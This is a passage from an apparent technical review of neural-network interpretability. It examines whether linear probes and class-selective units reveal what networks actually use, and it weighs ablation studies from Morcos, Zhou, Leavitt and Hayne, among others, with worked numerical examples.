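| X₂ → X₁ → R | No, for R | A cause of R |

The first graph is Haufe's example, with X₂ as the noise. In the third graph, X₁ helps predict the response because H affects both, and X₂ helps because the decoder can use it to subtract the part of X₁ that did not come from H. Changing X₁ or X₂ would not change the response. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) reaches the same result with a hidden cause that affects X₁, X₂ and R directly.

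In the last graph, X₂ affects the response only through X₁, so X₂ adds no information for a decoder that already has X₁. An image network could easily contain this arrangement. If a unit for floppy ears feeds a unit for dogs, a probe with access to both might give the ear unit no weight, but ablating the ear unit would change the output.

Probes in neural networks usually predict a property of the input, which corresponds to the first two graphs. R does not appear in those graphs, so such a probe cannot show which units affect the network's output. Weichwald and colleagues still think decoders are useful. They blame careless interpretation, and show that a decoder reveals more when a researcher also checks which features individually vary with the stimulus or response. For instance, a feature that varies with the response but adds nothing to the decoder is not a direct cause of the response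 among the measured features. This inference assumes that no two causal effects cancel out exactly, and it is mainly useful in brain imaging, where interventions are difficult.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, turn these worries into a general argument about representation. Their target is what they call the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They find the dictum in well-known studies and reviews, and reconstruct the reasoning behind it:

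1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain encodes something in that activity, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier roughly imitates how neurons read each other's signals, so whatever it can decode is in a usable format.

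Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear readout is biologically plausible, but deny that this is enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information. Neuroscientists distrust nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not exploit. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they use any difference that separates the conditions, including differences that play no part in the brain's code.

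Their best example is visual motion. Most neurons in the brain region MT respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half the neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet classifiers decode motion better from brain scans of V1. One study reported 86% accuracy for V1 and 65% for MT. This is probably because responses in early visual areas have a directional bias that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. So restricting the dictum to the regions where decoding works best would not help.

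Ritchie and colleagues regard decoding that predicts behaviour as better evidence than decoding alone, but still not enough to show that the brain uses the information. In one study, researchers could decode a shape's category from two visual regions, but decoding matched behaviour in only one of them, succeeding on the trials that people got right and failing on those they got wrong. Even when decoding matches behaviour, the region may hold information that only correlates with whatever drives the behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues would prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from how the activity patterns are arranged. For example, it might predict slower responses when a pattern lies close to the boundary between two categories.

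The argument is somewhat weaker for artificial networks. A brain scan measures blood flow in cubes of tissue more than two millimetres wide, so some of the uncertainty about what a classifier detects comes from the scanner. A probe gets exactly the same numbers as the next layer. But fitting the probe still takes no account of the next layer's weights, so the probe can use information that the next layer ignores.

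The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf separates two conclusions that someone might draw from successful decoding. Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can’t Do*, calls an inference "predictive" if it treats brain activity as a reliable sign of a mental process, and "functional" if it treats the activity as what carries the process out. Decoding supports the first kind, but many studies go on to draw the second. He gives three reasons for caution:

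- Classifiers respond to activity that may not belong to the process. One study could decode reinforcement from 30% of the locations it measured, spread across almost every major division of the brain.
- The weights depend on how the researcher balances accuracy against other goals, so they are a poor map of which regions matter.
- Classifiers "are not designed to track causes". They work equally well when they infer a cause from its effect, and they contain no information about what an intervention would do.

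The third explanation is the most fundamental, because better classifiers or more careful settings might resolve the others. Probes can still be used to detect a property, since that requires only a reliable sign of it. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar allowance when another system will take a network's sentence vectors as input, because then it matters only whether the information is present, not how it got there.

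### Can later layers use whatever a linear probe can read?

The best defense of linear probes is that each layer of an artificial network first applies a linear function to the activations it receives, so a single unit in the next layer could compute whatever a probe can.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, develop this into an argument about transformers. They focus on two places where a transformer applies a linear map to the residual stream. One is the unembedding, the final step, which multiplies the vector h by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary to produce a score for each token. The other is in the attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, which apply a linear map to whatever they move. The core of their argument is short:

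1. Suppose that a linear map W, followed by some weighting φ of its outputs, recovers the value of a feature from h. The result is φᵀWh.
2. This equals w·h, where w = Wᵀφ. The vector w does not depend on the input.
3. Two inputs with the same value of the feature must therefore have the same dot product with w. They can differ only at right angles to it.

A linear probe with weights w could then read the feature too. This would help explain why linear probes work so well on networks that are highly nonlinear overall.

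However, the argument shows that a linear readout implies a successful probe, and the dictum depends on the converse. The definition in step 1 requires only that some weighting φ could recover the feature, not that the network applies that weighting. The unembedding meets this condition easily. Saurez and colleagues give typical sizes of about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, so the matrix has far more rows than columns. As long as no column is a linear combination of the others, a suitable φ exists for every w. Any property that a linear probe can read exactly would then count as readable through the unembedding, including properties that the model ignores.

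Linear readability still hints at use when a property is hard to read from the input and becomes easier to read from layer to layer. In that case the network's layers have made it more readable, and training may well have favoured this because later layers benefit. This is a reasonable guess for the image classes in Alain and Bengio's experiment, which the network had to predict anyway. It is a much worse guess for tense in Ravichander's networks, where most of the information came with the word embeddings. To find out whether a network uses a particular property, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from a language model's activations and measures how much worse the model performs.

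### Why a failed probe does not rule out use

A network may still depend on a property that a linear probe fails to find, because most networks are not linear after the first step. Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, but their example is a network that keeps its accuracy after someone has suppressed the property, which is closer to an ablation than to a failed probe.

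Suppose that two units, a and b, are each either 0 or 1, and that the property is whether they differ. The cases that count as yes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those that count as no are (0, 0) and (1, 1). These are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them, and a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. But the next layer needs only two units to compute the property:

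max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

The XOR of two binary features a and b is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The network could base its entire output on this value, even though a linear probe on a and b would fail to recover it.

Saurez and colleagues produced a real example. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. They also replaced the transformer's linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20% right. In some runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So the model could solve the task with or without a linearly readable format.

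Even an ordinary transformer uses some information nonlinearly. It computes the attention from one token to another by multiplying their vectors together, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not cover features used in this way. Hewitt and Liang found a related limit when they tried to decode which word in a sentence grammatically governs another. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0%, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Some of that gain may come from memorisation, but when they chose settings to reduce memorisation, the probe with hidden layers still scored higher, at 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

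A probe can also fail because it is trained on too few examples or poor labels, or because it is applied to the wrong layer. In brain imaging, the measurement can be too coarse. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of regions in the macaque brain that respond to faces. Recordings from single neurons showed that some of these regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but a classifier could not decode this from brain scans of the same regions.

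A well-trained linear probe's failure can rule out only that the next layer gets the property from these activations in a single linear step. A researcher who wants to rule out more can try a nonlinear probe. But the more a probe can compute on its own, the weaker its success is as evidence about the network, as Hewitt and Liang's results with random tags show.

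## Are the most selective units the ones a network needs?

A unit that is far more active on dogs than on anything else works as a small probe, because a threshold on its activation separates dogs from other animals. Researchers have often described networks by publishing the images that most activate such units. Such descriptions would be a good guide to how a network works if the units that best separate the classes were also the ones it needs. From 2018, several groups used ablation to test this, and their results seemed to conflict.

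### Selectivity and damage in three image networks

Morcos and colleagues came to the question while studying memorisation. Networks they trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same images. The five that did best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst, so networks that did better on new images seemed to depend less on any single unit. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to ablation and also made their units less class-selective, which raised the possibility that selective units contribute little.

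To test this, they calculated each unit's selectivity index, set the unit to zero, and measured how much the loss rose on test images. They then calculated the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss. This is 1 if both rank the units in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Network | Images | Selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
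| Small fully connected network | MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 0.095 |
| 11-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | −0.428 |
| 50-layer convolutional network | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | Selective units no more damaging than others |

In the digit network, many highly selective units made almost no difference when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective units tended to be less important. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation between selectivity and importance.

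A known weakness of the selectivity index is that it gives a low score to a unit carrying a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and that selective units might be harmful. The evidence for harm is weaker, because a negative correlation shows only that removing selective units did less damage than removing others, not that it improved performance.

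### How an average over 365 classes hides a loss

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect. In one network, an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, they ablated a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

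The test set has the same number of photographs in each class, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the 365 classes:

- The loss on "youth hostel" contributes 23/365 ≈ 0.06 points.
- The loss on "bedroom" contributes 15/365 ≈ 0.04 points.

An overall drop of 0.2 points equals a total of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points across the classes, so these two classes account for roughly half of that total.

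The bed unit was one of many that mattered to a particular class. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

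The largest of 365 drops will look impressive even if the ablation had no real effect, because the network will misclassify a few more photographs from some class by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activation space at random, removed one of the new axes, and rotated the space back, so that each ablation removed a random direction instead of a unit. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit. Random directions had the same 365 chances of producing a large drop, so the extra damage from removing units reflects something about the units themselves.

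In another experiment, they chose a class and ablated the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on it, then repeatedly added whichever unit reduced accuracy the most further. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. This comparison makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the experimenters picked the units for the damage their removal did, and removing the worst five units in a layer will always do more damage than removing a random five. The experiment is good evidence that recognizing a class can depend on a few units, but the experimenters did not use selectivity to choose them.

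Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing it damages overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units did tend to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, put this correlation at about 0.22 and pointed out that many highly selective units were unimportant even by this measure. Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in how units rank by damage.

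Selectivity is more informative about which classes an ablation damages. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the class that ablating a unit would damage most, using the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On networks the classifier had not seen, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

The two studies agree about overall accuracy, so much of their apparent conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. But averaging over classes cannot easily explain the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each. A 23-point loss on one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points unless other classes improved. Zhou and colleagues saw some classes improve, but only slightly, and they did not study a network with so few classes.

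### Removing many units, one layer at a time

A study that removes one unit at a time could also miss the importance of selective units if they are redundant, like the two inputs of an OR gate. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore ranked the units and removed progressively more of them, starting from one end of the ranking. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, and averaged the results over at least 35 training runs for each setting.

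They simplified each unit's activation to "on" or "off" and calculated two scores. One was mutual information. The other was a version of selectivity that measures how far the unit's behaviour on one class departs from its behaviour overall:

selectivity = the largest value, over classes y, of Σ P(t | y) log₂[P(t | y) / P(t)]

The sum runs over both values of t, on and off. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Unit A is on for every image of one class and off for all other images. Unit B is on for every image of five classes and off for images of the other five.

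| Unit | P(on) | Selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits | ≈ 0.47 bits |
| B | 0.5 | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit | 1 bit |

Unit A is more selective, but unit B gives more information about the class of a typical image, so a network might depend more on B.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. Neither mutual information nor selectivity was a good guide to importance across the whole network, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked and removed units within one layer at a time, the relation reversed. In networks whose units output zero for negative sums, the more selective and more informative units were more important.

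They explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. Units tend to be more selective in deeper layers, and Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more damage in early layers. Invented numbers show how these two facts can combine:

| Layer | Unit | Selectivity | Damage when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
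| Early | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Early | 2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Late | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late | 4 | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit does more damage. Across all four, the two most selective units do the least.

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) take Amjad's results as a sign that redundancy makes single-unit ablation hard to interpret. Redundancy is a real problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the test on the whole MNIST network also removed many units and its results still agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Comparing units only with others in the same layer seems to have mattered at least as much. Hayne and colleagues (2022) addressed both issues by ablating groups of units within a layer.

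### Linguistic neurons and the sentiment neuron

Studies of language networks also reached different conclusions. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) looked for neurons that carry linguistic properties such as parts of speech. According to Amjad and colleagues, Dalvi's team trained a linear classifier on the activations of language models and translation networks, and ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier. Some properties depended on a few neurons and others on many. Ablating a fixed share of the top-ranked neurons harmed word tagging more than ablating the same share of low-ranked ones.

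This supports the idea that selective neurons matter, but language models and translation networks don't output part-of-speech tags. A classifier predicts the tags from the networks' activations, so a drop in tagging accuracy shows that the classifier needed those neurons, but doesn't show whether the network did. Dalvi and colleagues also raised this question by asking how important the neurons were to the overall task.

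*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) examined the best-known selective neuron in a language model. In 2017, Radford and colleagues had trained an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, on about 86 million Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative. When they fitted a linear classifier to the summary at the end of each review, this "sentiment neuron" had by far the largest weight.

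Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier without the neuron, and then with only the neuron. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
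| Sentiment neuron only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The sentiment neuron is an excellent predictor by itself, yet leaving it out lowers the score by less than one point on every collection. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons. A classifier trained on such a set usually did better than one trained on the sentiment neuron alone, so a lot of information about sentiment is elsewhere in the network.

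Later papers describe this result as an ablation of the sentiment neuron, but it differs from the ablations in image networks. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and left the LSTM unchanged. They also trained a new classifier each time, and that classifier could learn to rely on other neurons instead, whereas the later layers of an ablated network keep their old weights. The experiment therefore shows that sentiment can be decoded without the neuron, but not whether the LSTM uses the neuron when it predicts text.

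Donnelly and Roegiest's result is compatible with Dalvi's, because the two studies removed different numbers of neurons and only Donnelly and Roegiest let a new classifier compensate. In later language models, researchers have looked for sentiment in directions instead of neurons. Ablating one such direction removed most of a model's ability to classify film reviews. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment across a range of models.

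### Training a network without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos thought that ablation was the wrong tool for settling the dispute, because it can't show whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

They averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, a network with a mean selectivity of 0.35 has 0.35 added to its loss. Reducing its selectivity to 0.22 would lower the loss by 0.13 if the classification loss didn't rise.

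They trained three convolutional networks, with 20 runs per setting. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
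| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Encouraging selectivity harmed all three. Even the smallest positive α tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance.

The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to directions. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to directions. The maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which makes sense because the output layer still has to tell the classes apart with a weighted sum. A network's classes can be linearly decodable even when its individual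 units are not selective.

These experiments show that a network can learn to do without selective units, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. A network trained without them may learn a different way to do the task. The gain on Tiny ImageNet may also have causes other than the loss of selectivity, since the penalty acts on every unit throughout training.

### Selective units in the first epoch

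If networks can do without selective units, it is puzzling that they learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues (2023) looked to the training process for an explanation. They studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Its layers form four successive modules.

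Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues ablated units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. This did relatively more damage in the early epochs than later in the first and third modules, but the pattern was less clear in the second. Random ablations did about the same damage throughout training.

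They then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, with a very strong setting of α = −20. The result depended on when they switched it on:

- From the start of training, the penalty lowered accuracy substantially, and the network had not recovered after 60 epochs.
- From epoch 5, it made almost no difference. Starting after just one epoch was also nearly harmless.
- When they applied it only for the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20.

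Ranadive and colleagues speculate that a network behaves almost like a single linear function at the start of training, so later layers can use class-selective signals from early layers as a crude shortcut. Consistent with this, the activations of early and late layers were unusually similar in the first few epochs. If this is right, the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from a stage when they were useful.

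The claim that early selectivity is critical for successful training seems too strong, since a network that went without it for four epochs could still recover. A penalty this large may also disrupt a newly initialised network in other ways. But the timing helps explain how selective units can be common in trained networks without being very important.

### Disagreements that remain

In Ranadive's experiment on a fully trained ResNet-50, removing a module's most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order in the first three modules, and more damage in the last. Neither the outcome measure nor single-unit ablation can account for the result in the first three. The experiment removed many units, so redundancy between pairs of them is a less likely explanation. Averaging over 1,000 classes is also less of a problem than it was for the bed unit. If each selective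 unit were vital to a few classes, removing many of them should damage many classes and quickly lower overall accuracy.

This conflicts with what Amjad and colleagues found within layers. Their networks were small and fully connected, and they used a different measure of selectivity. Each of Ranadive's modules also contains several layers that differ in selectivity, so Simpson's paradox could still affect the results. Nobody in these studies ran both measures on both kinds of network, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

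The position of the layer matters too. Zhou's most striking examples come from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and Ranadive found that selective units were important in the last module of ResNet-50. Morcos and colleagues found no relation between selectivity and importance in their later layers, but they removed one unit at a time and measured the overall loss, which would make one harder to detect.

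A unit can be selective for properties other than class. A unit in an early layer that detects vertical edges would respond to photographs of almost every class, so its class selectivity would be low, yet the network might need it to recognize all of those classes. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not tested selectivity for such features. Ukita did so in a 2018 study described by Amjad and colleagues. In early layers, ablating the units most selective for edge orientation did more damage than ablating unselective ones, while ablations in deeper layers had little overall effect.

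## Did the 2022 study of four image networks falsify linear decoding?

Most of the studies of selective units compared the damage from an ablation with a unit's selectivity, which is only a rough substitute for what a trained probe can read. In *Much Easier Said Than Done: Falsifying the Causal Relevance of Linear Decoding Methods*, Hayne and colleagues trained probes on groups of units and then ablated the same groups, so they could compare each group's probe accuracy with the damage from removing it. The experiment counts against a common use of probes, but it refutes a narrower claim than the subtitle suggests. Part of the evidence also depends on how much each ablation changed the network's activations.

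### How the experiment worked

The four networks were AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all convolutional networks already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Hayne and colleagues tested AlexNet on 2,500 photographs from 50 of those classes, including "junco" (a small bird), "bookcase" and "brain coral". They used eight classes for the other three.

There are far too many possible groups of units to test them all. A layer of only 64 units has about 490 trillion different groups of 16. The experimenters therefore grouped units that behaved alike, using two averages for each unit:

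a = its mean activation on photographs of the target class
b = its mean activation on a random sample of photographs from other classes

They plotted every unit in a layer by its values of a and b and rotated the axes. A rotation of 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

s = (a − b)/√2, the unit's selectivity for the target class
m = (a + b)/√2, its magnitude

For example, a unit with a = 18 and b = 10 has a selectivity of 8/√2 ≈ 5.7 and a magnitude of 28/√2 ≈ 19.8.

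For each target class and each layer, the experiment then went as follows:

1. They sorted the units by selectivity and cut them into four strips with equal numbers of units.
2. They cut each strip into four by magnitude, which gave a 4×4 grid of cells, again with equal numbers of units.
3. They fitted a linear probe to the activations of the units in one cell, to predict the class of a photograph.
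4. They set every unit in that cell to zero, ran the network on photographs of the target class, and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking.
5. They did the same for the other 15 cells.

In a layer of 4,096 units, each cell holds 256. Hayne and colleagues studied seven layers of AlexNet and 50 classes, which gives 350 grids, one for each layer and class, or 5,600 cells. The cells in a layer all have the same number of units, which makes them easier to compare, because removing more units usually does more damage and a probe with more inputs is usually more accurate. They predicted that the most selective cells would rank highest in both tests.

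### Rank deficit

An image network scores every class, so researchers can rank the classes from most to least likely. The rank deficit is the number of places the correct class falls in this ranking after an ablation, averaged over the photographs of the target class.

Suppose there are four photographs of bookcases.

| Photograph | Rank before | Rank after | Places fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 241 | 240 |
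| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 102 | 100 |

The rank deficit is (240 + 0 + 60 + 100)/4 = 100. If the network ordered its 1,000 classes at random, a class that started in first place would fall 499.5 places on average.

The measure covers one class at a time, so it avoids the averaging that hid the importance of Zhou's bed unit. It also detects damage to photographs that the network had already misclassified, such as photographs 3 and 4 in the table. A measure of top-choice accuracy would miss their fall.

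Hayne and colleagues call rank deficit a direct measure of an ablation's effect on performance, since the network's accuracy depends only on the rank of the correct class. That rank does determine whether the network classifies a given photograph correctly, but the average rank deficit does not determine accuracy across photographs. In the example, the share of photographs with the correct class in first place falls from 50% to 25%. If the correct class had fallen by 100 places for all four photographs, the average rank deficit would be the same, but that share would fall to zero.

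### Where the probes did well and where the ablations did damage

The probes were most accurate at both ends of the selectivity scale, on cells whose units were either much more or much less active for the target class than for other classes. A probe can use either kind of unit. Probe accuracy also tended to rise with depth.

Ablating one corner cell of the grid, whose units were both the most selective for the target class and the most active, usually did far more damage than ablating its neighbours. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, ablating it moved "bookcase" down the ranking by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", the most damaging cell was in the same corner but in the last layer before the output, and no cell in any layer caused a rank deficit above 60.

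Ablating the corner cell did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other cells had much effect. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other cells mattered too, and in MobileNetV2 the cells with high magnitude were consistently important.

Hayne and colleagues describe the cells with the most accurate probes, then write that deleting "these neurons" has no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. This cannot be true of all those cells, because the cell whose deletion does the most damage is in the most selective strip. The claim is more plausible for the cells selective against the target.

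They suggest that magnitude explains why earlier studies found only a weak relation between selectivity and damage. Suppose the four cells in the most selective strip have rank deficits of 200, 12, 8 and 4, from the most active cell to the least. An experimenter who sorted units by selectivity alone would average the strong and weak effects together and see a deficit of 56. They also blame pooling across layers. In their data, units in early layers tend to be more active and more selective than those in later layers, so a group drawn from the whole network mixes the most active units of the late layers with ordinary units from the early ones.

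This seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues' finding that units become more selective with depth, but the two studies measure selectivity differently. Hayne's measure, unlike theirs, is a difference in activation, so it grows with the overall size of the activations. An early unit with average activations of 100 on the target and 80 on the rest has a difference of 20. A late unit with averages of 5 and 0 has a difference of only 5, even though it responds only to the target. On the ratio index that Morcos and colleagues used, the early unit scores 0.11 and the late unit scores 1.

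### What the result refutes

Finding the cells from which a probe decodes a class most accurately is not a reliable way to identify the cells a network depends on to recognize that class. Many cells in the experiment had high probe accuracy but a small rank deficit, meaning that ablating each one lowered the rank of the class only slightly.

The title covers more than this. Hayne and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop called "Understanding Deep Learning Through Empirical Falsification", which probably influenced the wording. In the text, they write more precisely that the partial overlap between the two maps "falsifies the specificity of linear probes for isolating function", meaning that a probe's success does not identify the units that matter.

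A probe that identifies juncos from a group of units has found real information about juncos in their activations, whatever effect removing those units has. Probe accuracy also has some value as a guide, since the most damaging cell was usually among those where probe accuracy was high. Hayne and colleagues themselves think that decoders are "likely somewhat effective" in practice because the units they pick out overlap with the ones that matter.

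An idealised grid shows how useful such an overlap could be. Suppose probes do well on the eight cells in the top and bottom strips and badly on the other eight, and ablation does damage only in the corner cell.

| | Ablation does damage | Ablation does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Probe does well | 1 | 7 |
| Probe does badly | 0 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns of results is

(1 × 8 − 7 × 0) / √(8 × 8 × 1 × 15) ≈ 0.26

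This relationship is weak, and seven of the eight cells selected by the probe are false positives. But the probe halved the number of cells to search and kept the one that matters. A researcher could reasonably use probes to list candidates and ablations to choose among them. The real grids are less tidy than this, especially in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where ablating cells outside the corner also caused damage.

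Hayne and colleagues also suggest that probe-based methods may find directions in activation space that have little effect on performance. Their experiment did not test this, because they ablated groups of units and never the directions the probes had learned. A probe fitted to a whole layer can combine units from all sixteen cells, and removing that combination may have a different effect from removing any one cell.

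### Zeroing an active unit changes more than zeroing a quiet one

The following objection is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions. Adding the formulas for s and m and dividing by √2 gives

a = (s + m)/√2

A unit's average activation on the target class is therefore highest when its selectivity and magnitude are both high, so the most selective and most active cell holds the units that are most active on photographs of that class. Only those photographs count towards the rank deficit. Zero ablation changes a unit's activation by its full value, so it tends to make its largest changes in the cell where Hayne and colleagues found the most damage.

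The table shows this calculation for six invented units. The last column gives the average change under mean ablation, assuming the unit's mean over the whole dataset is roughly b, since the target is only one class among many.

| Unit | a | b | s | m | Change when set to zero | Change when set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for the target, active | 18 | 10 | 5.7 | 19.8 | −18 | −8 |
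| Unselective, active | 14 | 14 | 0 | 19.8 | −14 | 0 |
| Selective against the target, active | 10 | 18 | −5.7 | 19.8 | −10 | +8 |
| Selective for the target, quiet | 8 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | −8 | −8 |
| Unselective, quiet | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.7 | −4 | 0 |
| Selective against the target, quiet | 0 | 8 | −5.7 | 5.7 | 0 | +8 |

We can measure the change from ablating a whole cell as the length of the vector of removed activations. If a cell has 256 units that each have an activation of 18, the length is √256 × 18 = 288. With activations of 8 it is 128, and with activations of 0 it is 0. Ablating the cells therefore changes the network's activations by different amounts, even though each cell contains the same number of units.

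The clearest problem is the quiet unit that is selective against the target. A probe can use this unit because its zero activation is a sign of the target class. But the unit is already at zero on photographs of the target, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The rank deficit must be zero whether or not the network uses the unit, so this part of the grid cannot provide a counterexample to the probe.

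The network may well use such a unit to rule out the target. In the toy network from the start, the dog score is 2h₁ − h₂. Suppose unit 2 is silent on dogs and active on cats.

| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | Dog score | Dog score with unit 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cat | 3 | 8 | −2 | 6 |

With unit 2 removed, the network mistakes the cat for a dog. An experimenter who tested only photographs of dogs would conclude that the unit doesn't matter for recognizing dogs. To detect its role, the experimenter would have to run the ablated network on photographs of other classes and check how far "dog" rises in the ranking. Hayne's design might still detect the unit when "cat" is the target, because the unit would be active on the cat photographs, but that result would appear in the grid for cats, not dogs.

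The cells that are selective for the target but less active are better counterexamples, because their units still respond to the target class. When activations cannot be negative, a unit's activation on the target (a) is at least as large as its selectivity (a − b), so a highly selective unit must also be fairly active on the target. The probes read these cells well and zeroing them changes the activations, yet the damage was small. The case against the probes therefore rests mainly on these cells. Even here, the effect could be small because other units carry the same information.

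### Can the size of the change explain the pattern?

A very active unit often contributes more to the output, so the large change caused by ablating it can reflect the loss of that contribution. As with any ablation, the question is whether an arbitrary change of the same size would have done as much harm.

The results are mixed. If only size mattered, ablating very active units should do damage even when they are unselective. That fits MobileNetV2, where cells with high magnitude were consistently important. It fits AlexNet and VGG16 less well, because few cells outside the corner had much effect there. In the table above, the active unselective unit changes by 14, nearly as much as the active selective unit, which changes by 18. But those numbers are invented and may understate the real gap between these cells, and Hayne and colleagues do not report the average activation in each cell.

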